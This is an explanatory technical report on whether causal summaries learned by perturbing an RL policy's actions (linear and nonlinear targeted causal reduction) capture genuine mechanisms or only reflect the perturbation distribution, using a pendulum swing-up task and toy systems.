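# Do causal explanations learned by perturbing a policy's actions describe real mechanisms or only the perturbations used?

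## Background: explaining a policy by disturbing its actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes what the program observes and returns an action. The rule is usually encoded in a neural network with so many parameters that nobody can work out the rule by reading them, so researchers look for other ways to explain why a policy succeeds or fails. One way is to disturb the policy's actions at random, record what happens to the reward, and fit a small causal model to the results. This fitted model, called the causal summary, serves as the explanation. It is an open question whether such a summary describes how the policy works or only how it responds to the kind of disturbance the experimenter chose.

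A pendulum makes a convenient example. A rod hangs from a pivot, a motor turns the pivot, and the policy has to swing the rod upright and keep it there. At each step the policy observes the rod's position and angular velocity and chooses a torque. The older Gym documentation of this simulated task gives a torque range of −2 to 2, which is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the policy must build up momentum by swinging back and forth. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode. According to the current documentation from the Farama Foundation, an episode starts at a random angle with a small random velocity, lasts 200 steps, and pays this reward at each step:

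r = −(θ² + 0.1 v² + 0.001 u²)

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, v is the angular velocity and u is the torque. The highest possible reward is zero, when the rod is upright and still with the motor off. The explanation has to account for the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode or a stated part of it.

### Why recorded episodes mislead

The easiest approach would be to record a few thousand ordinary episodes and look for features that go with a low return. Suppose large torques late in the episode turn out to be such a feature. Heavy use of the motor almost certainly doesn't cause the failure, because the reward formula subtracts at most 0.004 per step for torque, against nearly 10 for a rod that hangs straight down. More likely, the rod has tipped over, which sharply lowers the reward and also leads the policy to run the motor hard to get the rod back up.

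A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but changing the barometer's reading does not bring on a storm. Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that the reading therefore does not explain the storm. Correlations in a policy's behavior can mislead in the same way. Each action depends on the state before it and each state depends on the action before it, so nearly everything in an episode correlates with nearly everything else. Recording more episodes doesn't help much, because the policy keeps choosing the same actions in the same situations. Statisticians can sometimes infer causes from such data with extra assumptions, but in a simulator it is easier to make the system do something it would not otherwise have done.

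### Fixing an action and shifting it

A structural causal model is the standard way to say what "making the system do something" means. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by three parts: a directed graph of which variables depend directly on which, one equation for each variable, and a probability distribution for the noise. Each equation has the form

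X := f(Pa, U)

where Pa stands for the direct causes of X (its "parents" in the graph) and U for noise. For the pendulum, the variables are the state, action and reward at every step. The equation for an action is the policy itself, and the equation for the next state is the physics of the rod. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others alone.

The textbook intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. For example, the experimenter replaces the equation for the torque at step 20 with "torque = 1.5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this a setting intervention, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It removes every arrow into the variable in the causal graph, so the state of the rod no longer affects the torque at that step.

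A shift intervention is gentler. It keeps the old equation and adds a number:

X := f(Pa, U) + i

The policy still chooses its torque from what it observes, and the environment receives that torque plus i. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such changes "soft" interventions and gives the example of an experiment that adds random amounts of money to people's existing income. Some philosophical definitions don't count this as an intervention because they require the experimenter to be the only cause of the variable. The conditions in Woodward's 1997 paper are looser, and a randomly drawn shift seems to meet them because the change in torque comes entirely from the draw, affects the return only through the torque, and is uncorrelated with anything else that affects the return.

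*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) introduced a linear method (TCR) that requires no causal graph in advance, only some meaningful way to shift the variables. Kekić and colleagues later extended it to nonlinear summaries (nTCR). In the earlier *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II, but they had to supply the graph themselves, and their explanations covered single actions rather than the return of whole episodes. Shifts require numerical actions, so they cannot be applied directly to an action such as "turn left". For policies with such actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest disturbing the continuous parameters from which the policy draws its action.

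Even with numeric actions, shifting an action can have the same effect as fixing it when the motor has a limit. If the torque cannot exceed 2 in either direction and the simulator truncates the total, a shift of more than 4 always produces a torque at the limit, whatever the policy chose. Conference slides for *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) plot the pendulum's torque shifts on an axis from about −7.7 to 7.5. Shifts near those extremes must be rare if they come from a bell curve, but much smaller shifts can also reach the limit when the policy is already near full torque, as it may well be during a swing-up.

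### Why the policy's reaction is part of the effect

A push at step 20 changes the state at step 21. The policy observes the new state and picks a different torque, and the consequences continue to the end of the episode. The experimenter therefore measures the combined effect of the push and all of the policy's later corrections. Engineers call this a closed-loop effect.

A toy system shows how much the feedback loop matters. Suppose a position s follows the rule s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t), the goal is s = 0, and the policy chooses a(t) = −k·s(t), a correction proportional to the error. A single push of size δ puts the position off by δ after one step, (1−k)δ after two, and (1−k)²δ after three. The squared errors sum to δ²/(1−(1−k)²), which is about 1.3δ² for a policy with k = 0.5 and about 5.3δ² for one with k = 0.1. Disturbances are informative about policies because the physics and the push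 are identical in both cases and only the policy differs. If the experimenter had instead replayed a recorded list of actions with one of them altered, the error would have stayed at δ for the rest of the episode, whatever the value of k.

If k stays at 0.5 and every step gets a push in the same direction, the position settles 2δ away from the goal. If the pushes alternate in sign, the position ends up only 0.67δ away, and the cost per step is a ninth as large. Independent random pushes of the same typical size give a typical error of about 1.15δ. Alternating pushes largely cancel, while steady ones accumulate until the correction balances them. The same policy can therefore look fragile or sturdy depending on how the direction of the pushes varies over time, even when their size is the same.

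Feedback can also hide a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system in which X affects Y both directly and through a third variable, and the two effects cancel exactly. Intervening on X alone then never changes Y, although X is a direct cause of Y. Similarly, when a policy corrects small pushes almost perfectly, the return barely changes. A causal summary fitted to the return could then rank the torque at the moment of a push as unimportant, even though a motor failure at that moment might ruin the episode.

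### What exactly is in doubt

Before fitting anything, the experimenter has to choose a perturbation distribution, the probability distribution from which the action perturbations are drawn. This involves several choices. Kekić and colleagues made the following ones in their pendulum experiment, and could have made each differently.

| Choice | Pendulum experiment | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
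| Size | About where disturbances begin to hurt performance noticeably | Much weaker or much stronger pushes |
| Shape | Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero | Mostly nothing, with a rare hard kick |
| Correlation over time | A new draw for each step | A push that lasts for many steps |
| Steps disturbed | The first 75 of 200, with the return counted afterwards | Only steps when the rod is near upright |
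| Link to the state | None: each sequence of shifts recurs in 100 episodes | Pushes that always oppose the motion |
| Adding or replacing | Added to the policy's torque | Torque replaced by a random value |

These choices are sensible. The perturbations, for instance, are large enough to give a signal to learn from but small enough that the policy still behaves much as usual. But the pendulum and the policy, which the explanation is supposed to describe, don't determine these choices. Kekić and colleagues prove that for a certain class of causal models only one summary can match the full system exactly, and they take this to ensure that explanations "reflect meaningful causal patterns". Whether explanations do so is in doubt for trained policies in real tasks, where the match is approximate and somebody has picked one column of that table.

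In the best case, the summary transfers, so one fitted to brief random shifts also predicts what happens to the return under steady pushes, rare kicks or replaced actions. In a worse case, the summary is local, meaning that it is accurate for perturbations like those used to fit it and fails for others. A local summary can still be true and useful, provided that people know which perturbations it covers.

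The worst case is an artefact of the fit, where the summary scores well on the data but its content comes from the flexibility of the fitting procedure. Kekić and colleagues found this in small synthetic systems. When the shifts were weak relative to the background noise, an unconstrained fit lowered its error by distorting the distribution of its summary variable into several artificial peaks, and the explanation it recovered was further from the known answer. They added a penalty that discourages such shapes. An artefact like this may not produce a bad score, and may show up only when somebody refits the summary with another random seed or class of functions and gets a different explanation.

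Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers who study the insides of language models to make the same distinction. If editing a model's internal activity makes it refuse more requests, that supports a claim about the edit under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Weighing them more carefully would not distinguish them; only a magnet would. Similarly, another million episodes from the same perturbation distribution may not separate a transferable summary from a local one.

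### What would count as a genuine mechanism

Woodward offers a testable definition of "genuine". On his account, a relation is explanatory if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions on the conditions it mentions. His example is an equation that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may correctly predict the effect of modest changes in either, but it fails if someone drowns the plant in fertiliser or heats it to 1000°C. Woodward still considers it explanatory within the range where it holds. Coulomb's law of electric force also fails at very small distances, and he regards the difference between the law and the plant equation as one of degree, with a wider range of invariance giving a deeper explanation.

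He also shows why a good fit to the data cannot determine which explanation is better. Two systems of equations can imply the same statistics for every measured variable but disagree about what would happen if someone changed one of those variables directly. The better explanation is the one that correctly predicts the effects of more of these hypothetical changes.

Applied to policies, this means that a causal summary describes a genuine mechanism over a stated range of perturbations if it still predicts, without refitting, how the return responds throughout that range, including to kinds of perturbation absent from the data behind it. Without a stated range, the claim that a summary is genuine has no definite meaning. Woodward can easily rank two relations when the range of one contains the range of the other, but he offers no general measure, so if one summary holds under stronger perturbations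 and another under longer ones, it is unclear which should rank higher.

Nancy Cartwright objects that accounts of causation like Woodward's favour usefulness for manipulation over other criteria, such as a continuous physical process from cause to effect. Woodward replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that she offers no uncontroversial case in which the other criteria lead to a better judgment. A similar objection applies to explanations of policies. A summary of how the return depends on behaviour could pass every test of invariance without explaining how the neural network works internally. If "mechanism" means the network's internal computation, explaining it requires other tools.

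An explanation used to guide a repair should be invariant, though, because a repair is itself an intervention. For one pendulum policy, the summary in Kekić and colleagues pointed towards more negative torque. The obvious fix is to add a constant negative offset, but the evidence came from zero-centred shifts drawn anew at each step. In the toy system above, a constant push worsens performance three times as much per step as independent random pushes of the same typical size. The offset might well work on the pendulum, but an engineer who installs it is assuming that what was learned from random shifts also holds for a constant one.

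Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations helped people predict what an agent would do, but had no statistically significant effect on how much they trusted it. Whether a policy deserves trust depends on the disturbances that occur in use. These seldom resemble Gaussian noise drawn independently at each step; a worn motor, for example, consistently delivers too little torque.

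## How a causal summary is learned from perturbed episodes

A pendulum that happens to start near upright will earn a high return under almost any disturbance. To separate the effect of a disturbance from the luck of the start, the method repeats each disturbance many times. The experimenter first draws one vector of action shifts for a whole episode:

i = (δA₀, δA₁, …, δA_T₋₁), with each δA_t drawn from N(0, σ_t)

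Here T is the number of disturbed steps, and N(0, σ_t) is a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ_t. The experimenter shifts only the actions, and the states change as a result. The experimenter then runs a batch of episodes with this vector, letting the starting state and any other randomness vary, and records every state, action and reward. Then they draw a new vector and run a new batch. For the pendulum, Kekić and colleagues drew 100,000 vectors and ran 100 episodes with each, for a total of ten million episodes, or about 2,000 times as much experience as the policy had in training.

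The average return of a batch estimates how its vector of shifts affects the policy across all starting positions. The perturbation distribution already matters at this stage, because it determines which situations the recordings contain. If a policy balances the rod well and the shifts are too weak to knock the rod over, the data will contain very little information about how the policy recovers from a fall.

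The experimenter fits a model with only two variables to these recordings, a cause Z and the return Y:

Z = W₁ + ω(i)

Y = αZ + β + W₀

W₁ and W₀ are independent Gaussian noise, and α and β are numbers to fit. The tau map, τ, computes Z from the states and actions of an episode. The omega map, ω, converts the vector of shifts into a single number, the amount they move Z. In this model, shifts can affect the return, Y, only through Z. The two maps therefore contain nearly all of the explanation. The tau map shows which behaviour goes with a high or low return, and the omega map shows which disturbances bring that behaviour about.

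### Springs and masses

In an example from *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, the paper on the linear method, ordinary physics supplies both maps. Several point masses, joined by springs, move about in a plane while random outside forces push them. The quantity to explain is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass at the end. Anyone who wants the path of a single mass has to simulate all of them together, but the speed of the centre of mass is much easier to get. The springs pull in equal and opposite pairs, so their forces cancel in the total, and only the outside pushes and friction change the system's horizontal momentum:

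Z = Σ m_k v_k

Here m_k is the mass of point k and v_k is its horizontal velocity just after the last push. This is a linear tau map whose weights are the masses.

The omega map is linear too. If a push suddenly changes the velocity of mass k by Δv, it adds m_k Δv to the momentum, so the same change in velocity counts for more on a heavy mass than on a light one. Vertical pushes get a weight of zero. Friction makes early pushes count for less. If the system loses 5% of its momentum per step, the weight of a push ten steps before the last one is multiplied by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. In a simulation of four masses, the linear method learned omega weights proportional to the masses.

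With these maps there are two ways to work out what a set of pushes does. One is to push the simulated masses, let the simulation run, and compute Z and Y from the result. The other is to leave the masses alone, take the Z of the undisturbed system, add ω(i), and read Y off the two-variable model. Both ways give the same answer, so perturbing and summarising can happen in either order. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. In symbols, the requirement is that for every allowed i,

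P_sys(Y, Z | i) = P_sum(Y, Z | ω(i))

The left side is the distribution of return and cause when the experimenter applies i to the full system and passes each run through τ. The right side is the distribution the two-variable model gives when ω(i) shifts Z. The requirement applies to distributions rather than single runs because the starting state varies from run to run.

A summary that meets this requirement for every allowed perturbation is an exact reduction, regardless of how often each perturbation occurs. Exactness cannot usually be achieved for trained policies, so the method needs a measure of how far a summary falls short.

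### The consistency loss

The measure is the average mismatch between the two sides of that equation:

L = E_i∼P(i) [ D( P_sys(Y, Z | i) ‖ P_sum(Y, Z | ω(i)) ) ]

D measures how far apart two distributions are. E, with its subscript, is the average over vectors i drawn from the perturbation distribution P(i). Fitting the summary means adjusting τ, ω, α, β and the noise levels in small steps that lower L.

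P(i) therefore determines how much each error counts. If one perturbation in a hundred is a hard kick, errors on kicks get a hundredth of the weight, so a fit with a large error on kicks can still score better if it is slightly more accurate on the other ninety-nine. In 2020, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed measuring the largest mismatch over all interventions instead. Under that measure, the rarity of kicks would not matter as long as they were among the interventions. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* deliberately uses the average, which favours typical performance over the worst case.

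For D, the linear method starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match. The loss then splits into two parts, one that is large when Z does not move by the predicted ω(i) and one that is large when the relation between Z and Y changes under perturbation. A single line with slope α must fit all the perturbations. A low loss also means the model predicts the distribution of the return well on its own, again on average over P(i).

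The divergence is hard to estimate from samples unless one assumes something about the shape of the distributions. The method replaces the recorded distribution with a Gaussian that has the same means, variances and covariance, which yields a formula. For the part that concerns Z, the formula is

½ E_i∼P(i) [ (μ + ω(i) − m_i)²/σ² + s_i²/σ² − ln(s_i²/σ²) − 1 ]

where μ and σ² are the model's mean and variance for Z without any perturbation, and m_i and s_i² are the mean and variance of Z in the episodes that received i. The squared difference penalises a wrong prediction of the average. The remaining terms add up to zero when s_i² equals σ² and to more than zero otherwise, because a shift in the two-variable model moves the whole bell curve sideways and never widens it. If some shifts make a policy erratic without changing its average return, the summary has no way to express that.

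The Gaussian formula compares only means, variances and covariance. A flexible tau map can match those while giving Z almost any shape, which is how the artificial peaks described in the background section could arise. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss in the nonlinear method:

L_total = L + η E_i∼P(i) [ W( Z_i, N(0, 1) ) ]

Z_i is the cause in the episodes that received perturbation i, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which here is the area between the cumulative curves of Z_i and a standard bell curve. η sets the strength of the penalty and was 10 in the pendulum experiment. Entropy would have given a more direct penalty, but it is difficult to estimate from a limited number of episodes. Like the loss, the penalty is an average over P(i), so the same departure from the bell curve adds more to the penalty under a common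 perturbation than under a rare one.

The penalty is a drawback in tasks where episodes either succeed or fail, because the distribution of returns then has two peaks, and a Z that has to follow a single bell curve cannot reproduce them. Kekić and colleagues accept that some applications may require dropping the two-variable model's linear and Gaussian assumptions, which would make the model somewhat harder to interpret.

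### From straight lines to bumps

A linear tau map has one weight for each variable at each step, so a higher value of that variable either always raises Z or always lowers it. This works for momentum but is a poor fit for a pendulum, where leaning to the left of upright is as bad as leaning to the right. If a policy treats the two sides exactly alike, every episode has an equally likely mirror image with the same return and opposite angles, velocities and torques, so the linear weights come out as zero. Linear TCR can detect some one-sided failures, such as a rod that keeps tipping over in the same direction, but it cannot describe what a symmetrical policy does well or badly. It can also miss asymmetry in a policy. Kekić and colleagues report that it failed to separate clockwise from counterclockwise swings in a policy that did better at one than at the other.

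A neural network could represent nearly any relation, and Kekić and colleagues used networks for both maps in their tests on synthetic systems, where nobody needed to read the result. As an explanation of a policy, however, a network would need explaining itself. Their slides describe the function class of nTCR as a "middle ground" between linear maps and full nonlinearity. It is a sum of Gaussian bumps:

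τ(X) = Σ_j Σ_t Σ_k w_jtk exp( −(X_jt − c_jk)² / 2b_j² )

X_jt is the value of variable j at step t. Each bump has a fixed centre c and a fixed width b, and fitting changes only the weights w. The pendulum experiment used 128 bumps with evenly spaced centres for each variable at each step. Together the bumps can trace any reasonably smooth curve, including a U shape, but not fine detail, because each bump is eight spacings wide, or about 0.39 radians (22 degrees) for the angle. The omega map has the same form, with the shifts in place of the states and actions.

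The perturbation distribution also affects how coarse the map is. Kekić and colleagues space a fixed number of bumps between the smallest and largest values that each variable takes across the recorded episodes. Stronger shifts produce more extreme values, and the wider range makes the map coarser. In the pendulum, the angle stays between −π and π and the simulator caps the velocity, so this mainly affects the omega map.

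In the slides by Kekić and colleagues, the vertical axis of that map runs from −7.65 to 7.51. If these are the most extreme of the 7.5 million shifts in the data (100,000 vectors of 75 steps), the standard deviation was roughly 1.5, and only about 0.3% of the shifts were larger than 4.4 in either direction. Shifts that large take up about two fifths of the map's height, but the colours there are based on only a few hundred of the 100,000 vectors at each step.

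### Reading the heat maps

Each variable's fitted map can be plotted as a heat map, with the step on the horizontal axis, the variable's value on the vertical axis, and colour showing how much that value contributes to Z at that step. An episode's Z is the sum of the contributions along its path through all the maps. In the pendulum maps, paths through red regions are associated with higher returns and paths through blue regions with lower ones.

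Colours are only comparable within a column, between different values at the same step. Adding a constant to every entry at step 10 and subtracting it from every entry at step 40 leaves Z unchanged for every episode, so a solidly red column at step 10 does not show that step 10 matters. The overall scale is also arbitrary, because doubling τ and ω while halving α gives the same predictions of the return. Deeper colours alone therefore do not show that one policy is more sensitive than another.

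Some areas of a map may not be based on any data. The bumps for a variable cover the same range at every step, but the range that episodes cover varies from step to step. A pendulum episode starts with a small velocity, but the first column of the velocity map extends from −8 to 8. Most of that column gets its colour from the overlap between neighbouring bumps and from how the fitting procedure treats weights that no episode affects.

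A disturbance can affect the outcome even where the tau map is blank. The omega map shows that effect. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* gives the example of a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, where each variable passes its value on unchanged apart from noise. The exact tau map has weights (0, 0, 1), because everything that reaches Y goes through X₃. The exact omega map has weights (1, 1, 1), because a disturbance to any of the three reaches Y. Similarly, an early torque may not appear in a pendulum's tau map if the later angle and velocity already carry its effect.

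The omega map has its own limitation because every starting position receives the same shifts. A clockwise push at step 20 may help the rods that are swinging clockwise and hinder the others. If the gains and losses balance, the average return does not change, and the map shows no effect even though the push mattered in nearly every episode.

### What a sum of bumps cannot express

Each bump depends on one variable at one step, and the map adds the bumps up. Changing the torque at step 20 therefore has the same effect on Z whatever the velocity is at step 20 and whatever the torque is at step 21. This matters for a swing-up, because a torque adds energy when it acts in the direction the rod is moving and removes energy when it acts against it. An additive map can't express the rule "push the way the rod is moving". It can partly approximate the rule when most episodes follow similar paths,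 because the step number then gives some indication of the direction of motion.

The toy system from the background section shows how large the error can be. A position drifts from zero, and the policy corrects half of the error at each step. A single push of size 1 produces a total squared error of 1.33. Two such pushes at successive steps produce a total of 4 if they point the same way, but only 1.33 if they point in opposite directions. An additive omega map has one contribution for each push and no term for the pair. If all combinations of direction are equally common, its best prediction is 2.67 every time, which is the correct average but wrong for every pair.

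An additive tau map can represent the cost in the toy system because the cost is a sum of squared positions, one for each step, and the positions already include the accumulated effect of earlier pushes. An additive omega map still cannot represent how the pushes produce that cost. A good match between τ and the return is therefore weak evidence that ω correctly predicts what a combination of disturbances will do.

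### Who chooses the perturbations

To choose the size of the shifts, Kekić and colleagues ran policies under increasingly strong disturbances, plotted the average return against σ, and took the point where the return begins to fall significantly. If this rule were applied separately to two policies for the same task, the more robust one would get larger shifts, which might explain part of the difference between their summaries. The slides show the same range of shifts for both pendulum policies, so the experiment probably avoided this problem.

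The rule for size leaves the shape, timing and correlation of the shifts open. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* warns that the solutions "may depend on the choice of the prior", its term for the perturbation distribution, and in particular on which variables receive interventions. It describes the distribution as reflecting the relative importance the experimenter gives to different interventions. It recommends making the most relevant interventions the most likely, so that the summary captures "the most domain-relevant variations of the target".

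This dependence is arguably a feature. A summary with a single cause will usually be wrong about something, and an engineer who knows which disturbances occur in practice will want it to be accurate for those. Some questions about causes also have no answer until we specify what varies. For example, fertiliser explains the differences in yield on a farm where all the fields get the same rain, while rain explains them on a farm where all the fields get the same fertiliser, even though plants grow the same way on both. Similarly, an engineer who has measured the jitter of a worn gearbox could draw the shifts from those measurements, and the summary would then explain how that jitter lowers the return.

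This argument works only if somebody has put such knowledge into the distribution. Kekić and colleagues allow for either a distribution based on expertise or an "uninformative" one, such as independent Gaussian draws, which they used for the trained policies. Independent draws still give some disturbances more weight than others. The average of 75 draws is nearly always close to zero, and only about one or two in 100,000 such vectors would have an average more than half a standard deviation of a single draw away from zero. Lasting pushes in one direction are therefore almost absent from the pendulum data, and a wrong prediction about them adds almost nothing to the loss, even though nothing about pendulums suggests that such pushes are unimportant.

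This dependence misleads a reader who takes a heat map as a description of the policy, because some of the map's pattern comes from a default setting. The problem is worse if two equally sensible distributions produce maps that disagree. The consistency loss cannot settle the disagreement, because it is averaged over one of the two distributions, and each summary would probably score better on the distribution it was learned from.

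## When theory guarantees a single answer

If only one summary could fit, two sensible perturbation distributions would not produce different summaries. Kekić and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for nTCR, but its conditions are demanding, and most of them fail for the pendulum.

### At most one exact summary

The theorem applies to systems of the form

X := f(X) + U + i
R := f₀(R, X) + U₀

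where X contains all the states and actions of an episode, R contains the rewards, i is the vector of shifts, and U and U₀ are independent noise. The first line isn't circular, because each state or action depends only on earlier ones. Noise and shifts both enter by addition, and the shifts affect the rewards only through X.

The theorem also requires that the noise U have a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, that the slope α between cause and return not be zero, and that the summary match the full system exactly for every vector i, whatever its size and direction. Under these conditions, any other exact summary differs only in that Z is rescaled or shifted by a constant.

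The proof starts from average returns. If τ belongs to an exact summary, then for every i

E_i[Y] = α E_i[τ(X)] + β

because the noise W₀ averages to zero. Suppose that another map, τ̃, also satisfies this equation, rescaled so that α and β are the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives E_i[τ̃(X) − τ(X)] = 0 for every i. The two maps may still give different values of Z in individual episodes, but the differences average out whichever shifts the experimenter applies.

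Noise and shifts enter X in the same place, so solving the equations in order of time gives X = g(U + i) for some function g. A shift simply slides the noise along. Let D(u) = τ̃(g(u)) − τ(g(u)) be the disagreement between the maps and p the density of the noise. The condition becomes

∫ p(u − i) D(u) du = 0 for every i

The integral is a moving average of D with weights p, which is how software blurs a photograph. The two maps must therefore agree after blurring, wherever we centre the blur.

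The Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, shows when two maps that agree after blurring must be identical. Blurring multiplies each wave by a number that depends on its wavelength. If D, the difference between the maps, vanishes after blurring, each of its waves must have either a height of zero or a multiplier of zero. The theorem assumes that no multiplier is zero, so every wave in D has a height of zero and the two maps are identical.

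Some ordinary kinds of noise violate this assumption. If the noise is uniform between −½ and ½, blurring averages D over a window of width 1. A sine wave with period 1 averages to zero over every such window. Adding that wave to τ would therefore not change the average of Z under any shift.

Gaussian noise satisfies the assumption, but only barely for short waves. It multiplies the height of a wave of length λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A wave of length 5σ keeps 45% of its height, one of length 2σ keeps 0.7%, and one of length σ keeps about three billionths. With a finite number of episodes, nobody could tell from average returns whether the finest ripples in a tau map are real. The wide bumps of the pendulum maps help because they cannot represent fine ripples.

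Requiring a match for every i is also a strong assumption. It covers steady pushes, rare kicks and every other fixed sequence of shifts, so a summary that satisfies it transfers among all of these by assumption. The theorem shows that if some summary works for all of them, there is only one, but not that a summary learned from one kind of push will work for another. The theorem also does not cover state-dependent disturbances, such as pushes that always oppose the motion, or replacing the torque with a random value. Kekić and colleagues construct a family of models that have exact summaries, but this gives no reason to expect one for a trained policy.

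### What the perturbations have to cover

An experimenter sees only the shifts that the perturbation distribution produces. In an appendix, Kekić and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this situation. It keeps the conditions on the system and also requires the perturbation distribution to have a positive density at every vector of shifts. A summary with a consistency loss of exactly zero is then again unique up to constants.

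The loss is an average of mismatches that are never negative, so it can be zero only if the mismatch is zero wherever the density is positive, which here means everywhere. The rest of the proof is unchanged because it uses only averages, so the result holds even for the Gaussian version of the loss, which compares only means, variances and covariance.

In this ideal case, the experimenter's choice of distribution makes no difference. Shifts drawn anew at each step and shifts that vary slowly over time can both have a positive density everywhere. When both do, the same single summary has zero loss under each.

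Kekić and colleagues point out that any experiment uses a finite number of shift vectors, so nobody can evaluate an average over infinitely many. They could not prove uniqueness for a finite number in the nonlinear case. They conjecture that if the perturbation distribution has zero density throughout some open region, so that perturbations in that region never occur, then any summary with zero loss is one of infinitely many.

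Kekić and colleagues argue for the conjecture but do not prove it. They start with a function k(i) that is zero for every shift in the data and non-zero for some of the shifts that never occur. They then look for a disagreement D that becomes k when the noise blurs it, by dividing the Fourier transform of k by that of the noise density (deconvolution). Adding D to the tau map changes the average of Z only under shifts that never occur, so the change cannot be detected from the average returns in the data. Zero loss also requires the variances and the covariance to match. They expect some of the infinitely many possible functions to meet these requirements too, but do not show that any do.

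Whether the deconvolution step works seems to depend on the noise. The following check is independent of the paper. Take a single variable with Laplace noise, whose density exp(−|u|/b)/2b has a sharp peak and long tails. Deconvolution then has a simple solution:

D = k − b²k″

where k″ is the second derivative of k. If k is a smooth hump between 5 and 6, D is also zero outside that interval, and its positive and negative parts cancel on average for every shift below 5 or above 6. An experimenter who never applied shifts between 5 and 6 could not detect this error from average returns.

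With Gaussian noise the same step appears to fail. Gaussian blurring makes a function so smooth (analytic) that its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. A blurred function therefore can't be zero for all the shifts in the data and non-zero elsewhere. The conjecture would then be false for the tau map, although omega maps could still differ on shifts that never occur. This helps little in practice, because extending a function in this way magnifies small errors enormously. As the calculation for short waves shows, a large ripple in the tau map may change the average returns by only a few billionths.

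### Linear systems need far less data

The guarantees for linear TCR are much stronger. In the simplest case, where the target is a single variable, *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* considers systems of the form

X := AX + U + i
Y := aᵀX + U₀

with independent Gaussian noise. The matrix A contains the direct effects of the variables in X on one another, and the vector a contains their direct effects on Y. If every variable in X receives shifts, exactly one linear summary has zero loss, up to scale:

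τ = a
ω = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹a

As in the chain example from the previous section, the tau weights are direct effects on the target and the omega weights are total effects along every path.

The perturbations can satisfy either of two conditions. One is that their distribution has a density and covers some neighbourhood of zero, however small. The other requires only a finite list: the undisturbed system, plus as many linearly independent vectors of shifts as there are shifted variables. With 75 shifted variables, 75 vectors would be enough, for example a single push at each step in turn. (This assumes enough episodes per vector to remove sampling error.)

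Such limited perturbations are enough because in a linear system the average effect of a vector of shifts is a weighted sum of its entries. If two weighted sums agree on 75 linearly independent vectors, or throughout a small region around zero, they agree on every vector. A steady push is the sum of 75 single pushes, so its average effect is the sum of their average effects, even if nobody has applied a steady push.

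The extrapolation depends on assuming linearity, which the data cannot confirm for pushes they don't include. In the toy system from the earlier sections, two successive pushes in the same direction incur three times the penalty of one push, whereas linearity predicts twice the penalty. An experimenter who tried one push at a time would have all the vectors the linear theorem requires and would still predict the wrong penalty for two pushes.

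### Does the pendulum meet the conditions?

Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the class of models in their propositions, and they leave more general classes to future work. They do not analyze whether the pendulum belongs to that class, so the checks below are this report's own inferences from their published settings and the simulator's design.

The theorem requires a match for shifts on every state and action, but the pendulum experiment shifts only the torque. Over the 75 disturbed steps, the maps for angle, velocity and torque use about 225 values per episode, and the experiment shifts only the 75 torque values. The perturbation distribution therefore has no density over the full set of possible shifts, let alone a positive one.

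*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* proves that shifting only some of the variables can leave more than one optimal summary, even in a linear system. If an experimenter shifts only X₁ and X₂ in the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, a summary that uses X₂ as the cause has zero loss, and so does one that uses X₃, because every shift reaches Y through both. X₃ predicts Y better, but the experimenter manipulated X₂ directly. The paper favors X₂ for causal interpretation, although the loss does not determine that choice.

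The pendulum has the same structure. The experimenter shifts only the torque, which changes the velocity at the next step and, through it, the angle. Credit for a good episode could therefore move between the torque map and the velocity map without much effect on the loss. The starting angle is an even clearer case because no later shift of the torque can change it. Adding to Z any function of the starting angle that averages to zero would leave the average of Z the same under every shift. Variances and covariances might rule out some of these alternatives, but the proof of uniqueness uses only averages, so it cannot exclude them.

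The theorem also requires noise with a density over all the states and actions. Simulators based on ordinary physics usually have no noise after the start, so their causal models are deterministic unless someone adds it. For example, *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* simulates a ball rolling between two valleys and adds random noise to its velocity at every time step, in addition to the deliberate shifts.

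The standard pendulum simulator adds no such noise; the same state and torque always produce the same next state. The randomness comes from the starting angle and velocity, and perhaps from the policy, since policies trained with PPO can draw each torque from a bell curve. These sources supply at most 77 random numbers for about 225 recorded values, so the noise cannot have a density over all of them. The simulator also draws the starting angle and velocity from uniform distributions, whose Fourier transforms have zeros, as in the sine-wave example.

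The theorem assumes that a shift of 3 always adds 3 to the variable. The pendulum's motor limit breaks this assumption if the simulator truncates the total torque. Truncation would fit the slides by Kekić and colleagues, where recorded torques range from −2 to 2. If it occurs, about 18% of shifts of the size estimated earlier would hit the limit even when the policy outputs zero torque. When the policy already uses full torque in one direction, half of the shifts would have no effect.

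**A return with a constant spread.** This condition comes from the form of the two-variable model. If W₁ has mean μ and variance σ₁², and W₀ has variance σ₀², the model's return under shifts i has the distribution

Y ~ N(αμ + β + αω(i), α²σ₁² + σ₀²)

The shifts appear in the mean but not in the variance, and an exact reduction requires the same of the pendulum's actual returns.

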